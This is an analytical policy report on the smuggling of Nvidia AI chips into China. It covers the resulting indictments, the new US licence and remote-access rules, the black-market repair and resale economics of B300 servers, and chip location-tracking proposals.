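The day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the case "a clear failure of industry self-policing". Its *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) argues that Chinese demand is too strong for companies to manage voluntarily. FDD wants Congress to write stronger due-diligence duties into law, limit Chinese companies' access to AI chips wherever they are, and give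 BIS more resources.

The brief is careless in places. It gives $150 million for the spring 2025 shipments that the Justice Department valued at $510 million, and it describes the charges as primarily customs violations, although the most serious count is conspiracy to break export-control law. Still, its main argument is sound. A partner loses money when it refuses a sale, and it suffers little of the harm if the chips later help the Chinese military. Government inspectors can be deceived too, as the alleged December 2025 trick shows, but they have no sale to lose, and they can use subpoenas, search warrants and the threat of prison. Investigators can use those powers, which no OEM's compliance team has, to obtain private messages like those in the ALX case.

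Warren's letter of 1 June 2026 put the question to Nvidia's board. She wrote to the general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's Audit Committee, and asked four things:

1. Does the committee agree that the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products is a material legal or regulatory risk?
2. Has it evaluated export compliance, customer checks and the monitoring of products after sale since the Super Micro indictment?
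3. Has it commissioned any independent evaluation of the compliance programme?
4. What records did it receive to support executives' claims that there was "no evidence" of diversion?

She asked for answers by 18 June, but it is unclear whether Nvidia replied. Her fourth question was the most pointed, because an honest answer would show whether Huang's "no evidence" remarks followed a search for evidence. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. This may suggest that it was not satisfied with its existing checks, though by then Congress was also pressing it hard.

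### Licences for five countries

In November 2026 the Commerce Department began relying less on sellers' judgement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The bureau chose these five because they present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add more. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments, and the bureau may still revise it.

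Chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. American cloud companies can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia without applying for each shipment.

For everyone else, the requirement applies whatever the seller knows or suspects. Under the old system, an OEM could ship to a customer in Singapore if it believed what the customer said. Now it must apply first, and government officials can review the customer before the chips leave. The requirement would probably have caught much of what ALX allegedly did, since its shipments went to Singapore and Malaysia. It would not have covered the customers ALX claimed to have in Japan.

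A second part of the rule covers remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The licence requirement still depends on what the exporter knows, but BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including indirect ownership. This is much stricter than the older approach, which generally let sellers take a customer's word if they saw no red flag.

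The new country requirement does not apply to sales inside the United States, so it does not stop Aivres or RiCloud from buying chips in California. Aivres would now need a licence to send them to a company like Megaspeed.

The effects appeared within a week. Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping GPU servers to four Southeast Asian countries, perhaps temporarily. If the report is correct, Nvidia can restrict where its partners sell. CNBC reported that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale, including thousands of B300s, apparently because they had intended the chips for data centres with Chinese customers.

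## The claim that chips without service and support are a losing proposition

Nvidia also argues that data centres built from chips that have slipped past the screening are a "losing proposition" without its service and support. If that is right, a buyer in China ends up with an expensive machine that gradually stops working. How fast this happens depends on what only Nvidia can supply after a sale.

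### What a server needs after the sale

A server can't use its GPUs without drivers, the programs that connect the GPUs to the operating system. Nvidia offers drivers on a public download page, and much of the AI software that runs on top of them is free. Anyone can therefore download or copy some of the "updates" mentioned in Nvidia's statement.

Firmware is harder to get. This low-level software, stored on the boards, controls power, cooling and the links between GPUs. Nvidia and the OEMs reserve some updates for registered customers. A server with old firmware usually keeps running, but its bugs and security holes remain.

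Many companies make replacement fans, power supplies and cables, but only Nvidia supplies new GPU modules. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail within the warranty period, normally three years, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Free replacement is probably the most valuable thing the owner of a smuggled server gives up.

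Engineering help matters most to a company connecting thousands of GPUs for the first time, but China's large technology companies have engineers who have worked with Nvidia hardware for years. Some buyers may also get official help before the chips are diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research group's estimate of chip smuggling, quotes reporting on a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

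US law already forbids Nvidia from repairing or replacing restricted products in China, so its warning added no new penalty. Buyers have been able to account for the lack of a warranty since 2022. An H100 also runs without authorization from Nvidia, so an unsupported one still works until a part fails.

### The repair trade

When parts fail, Chinese owners can pay companies other than Nvidia to fix them. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies were repairing banned Nvidia GPUs, mostly H100s and previous-generation A100s. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before moving into AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

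The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the second about 10% of the GPU's original price. They replaced broken parts, repaired fans and traced faults in circuit boards and memory. The trade is legal in China, though the repairers asked Reuters not to name them.

Eleven days before the ALX statement, Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia used "nonstarter" again in the ALX statement, but its earlier claim was narrower and concerned unsupported use.

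Repair capacity may still be a limit. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip needed one repair every three years, they would need about 155,000 repairs a year. A dozen companies averaging 350 repairs a month could do about 50,000 a year. But most of those chips were still fairly new, and the repair trade was growing quickly when Reuters described it.

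### What buyers pay

Goods sold without a warranty are usually cheaper than the same goods with one. In China, smuggled Nvidia servers cost more.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of chips had been smuggled in three months. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The most popular chip was the B200, from the Blackwell generation. Distributors sold racks "about the size of a large suitcase" for around $489,000, roughly 50% above the average US price for similar products, PC Gamer reports. The racks came with the components and software needed to plug them into an existing data centre. Some sellers offered testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES, so buyers could get a substitute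 for the service that Nvidia withheld.

Prices in China for servers with the newer B300 rose steeply in 2026. An eight-GPU server costs about $550,000 at the factory in the United States, according to the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) in *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"). Traders in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April, more than 15 million in September and at least 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

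These are asking prices in a chaotic market, and some of the highest may be for servers that don't exist. Caijing followed a middleman who went to a Shenzhen hotel because he had heard that an owner of B300s was staying there. He found forty or fifty people waiting, all of them also middlemen. After two months he had not closed a deal.

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling by combining alleged diversions, adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, with a separate estimate of how much Chinese resellers handle. Neither part depends on B300 quotes. Its median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled through 2025, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. For ALX, Epoch AI counts about 1,600 H100s, the higher of the two readings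 of the court papers. Epoch AI measures deliveries and can't tell how many of the chips still work, though years of repeat orders suggest that many do.

### A worked comparison

The comparison below shows how missing support affects the yearly cost of each working GPU in one eight-GPU B300 server. It excludes electricity, space and staff, which cost about the same with or without Nvidia's support.

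The supported server costs $550,000, or $68,750 per GPU. If it lasts four years and Nvidia immediately replaces every failed GPU for free, the yearly cost is about $17,000 per GPU. The replacement assumption is generous to Nvidia, since the warranty normally ends after three years and support contracts cost money.

快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) gives a June 2026 price of about $1.1 million for the diverted server, or $137,500 per GPU. Spread over four years, that is $34,400 per GPU a year. The assumed failure rate is one per GPU every three years, which is within Reuters's range, and the assumed repair cost is 10% of the original price, or about $6,900. Three further assumptions have no source: every failure takes the GPU out of use for a month, one failed GPU in ten is beyond repair, and the owner replaces it at the black-market price.

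An average failure then costs about $19,900, which adds $6,600 a year. The GPU is also idle nearly 3% of the time. Allowing for that, each working GPU costs about $42,000 a year.

| Eight-GPU B300 server | Price | Yearly cost per working GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, US price | $550,000 | $17,000 |
| Diverted, at the 50% premium of July 2025 | $825,000 | $32,000 |
| Diverted, June 2026 | $1.1 million | $42,000 |
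| Diverted, October 2026 | $2.5 million | $93,000 |
| Diverted, early December 2026 | $3 million | $111,000 |

At the June price, the diverted system costs about two and a half times as much as the supported one. Roughly $17,000 of the $25,000 difference comes from the higher purchase price and the other $8,000 from missing support.

Whether the diverted server "loses" depends on the value of its computing power, which can be estimated from American rental prices. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the South China Morning Post. That comes to $63,000 a year for constant use. By this measure, the diverted server is no longer worth buying above about $1.7 million, or about $1.5 million if power and space cost $5,000 per GPU a year.

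At June's price of $1.1 million, the server was comfortably profitable. Breakdowns alone would make it a losing proposition only if each GPU failed more often than once every eleven months, or if the whole server had to be scrapped after two and a half years.

By December the asking price was $3 million, well past the break-even point. To break even, an owner would need to earn about $12.70 an hour from each GPU, 77% more than the American rental price. Nvidia's economic claim looks much stronger at that price, but because of the price itself rather than the lack of service and support. Even with free repairs and no downtime, the server would cost $94,000 per GPU a year. Scarcity makes it a bad purchase, and much of that scarcity comes from export enforcement.

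Early buyers benefited from the same scarcity. A company that bought a B300 server in April could have offered it in October for more than twice what it paid.

The calculation probably understates how much failures disrupt a large cluster. At these failure rates, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs loses one almost every day, and each time a training run may have to go back to its last saved copy. Owners can keep spare GPUs, but they are expensive at black-market prices. Nvidia's July wording was about data centres, where its argument is strongest.

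### What else a Chinese company could use

A Chinese company has to compare a smuggled server with whatever it can get legally, since it normally can't get a supported one at the American price.

Chinese buyers could get some Nvidia chips legally. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rules covered the H200 but not Blackwell or its successor, Rubin, Newsday reports. Nvidia could sell only to approved customers, and the US government would take a 25% fee, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Washington still considered H200 licences case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

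One weaker chip is the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit earlier export limits. The United States blocked it in April 2025 and let sales resume that July, but China then restricted imports, Epoch AI notes. In mid-2025, an eight-GPU H20 server likely cost just over 1 million yuan, while a smuggled B200 server cost over 3 million. The B200 server had roughly 15 times the raw processing speed for about three times the price. The gap is much smaller for inference (running finished models), where memory speed often matters more. For training, the smuggled server was better value even if some of its GPUs broke.

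Chinese chips come with local support and no smuggling risk. In 2025, Reuters described Huawei's chips as less powerful than Nvidia's, and switching to Chinese chips means adapting software written for Nvidia hardware. 方 reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have still begun shifting their 2027 hardware budgets towards domestic chips. If those chips improve quickly, Nvidia's prediction could come true because buyers have a better alternative to smuggled chips.

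Renting chips abroad used to be the best option for many Chinese companies, since the data centre owner had Nvidia's full support and the tenant connected over the internet. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has limited this. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a foreign data centre needs a US licence once it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

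The new rule has pushed customers back towards hardware inside China. 方 reports that rental prices for B300s there rose by nearly 10% after mid-November, while American rental prices fell by about 7% from October. Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s, and buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and even A100s. People were therefore still paying for unsupported chips that Nvidia had launched in 2020.

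### Whether Nvidia could do more than refuse support

A kill switch would make Nvidia's warning literally true, but Nvidia rejected the idea outright in August 2025, mainly because of the hacking risk. According to Export Compliance Daily, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ...". "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it added.

The argument against a kill switch is strong. Attackers who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' or banks' computers along with the smugglers', and foreign customers would have to trust that Washington would never order Nvidia to use it. A softer version, in which chips stop working unless Nvidia renews a licence every few months, has the same problems. Nvidia's position had not changed by December 2026.

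Nvidia also had a business reason to emphasize this point. Chinese regulators were investigating possible back-door access in the H20 just as Nvidia was preparing to sell it in China again, according to the OECD's *China Faces AI Chip Security Risks Amid Nvidia Export Controversy* (2025). When Reuters reported that month that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (OODA Loop's *Nvidia*).

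Checking a chip's location is different from disabling it. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is near the server. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Georgetown University researchers cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between neighbouring data centres or show who is renting the chip.

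Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It was free and optional, and Nvidia promoted it partly as a way to monitor GPU health, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance plan was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

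The requirement has no start date yet, and Nvidia has not said what happens to companies that refuse. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. It relies on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia supports only on Blackwell and its newest generation, Vera Rubin, so it would leave out H100s like those in the ALX case. A skilled adversary could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

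Even so, the tool could help. A smuggler can stop a chip from reporting, but if 500 GPUs in Johor all stopped reporting in the same week, inspectors would have a reason to visit. Nvidia can also back the requirement by threatening to withhold future chips, which is a stronger threat than refusing repairs. It now reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates any chips. A sales executive at one Nvidia partner told Martin that he worried about delays for honest customers in Malaysia, but would adopt the tool if it helped them get approval.

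The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. Faisal reports that the Commerce Department would have to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips overseas or monitoring stocks of them there. The draft allows data centre inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

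The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia is now imposing its own location tool, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though a feasible tool can still be easy to evade. Opponents have a better case that tracking would reduce foreign buyers' trust, since Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and other foreign buyers may dislike them too.

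On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. One of the two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, but Congress had not passed it by 5 December. Even if it does, the tracking rules would apply only to chips shipped from then on, and the owners of chips already in China have no reason to report where they are.
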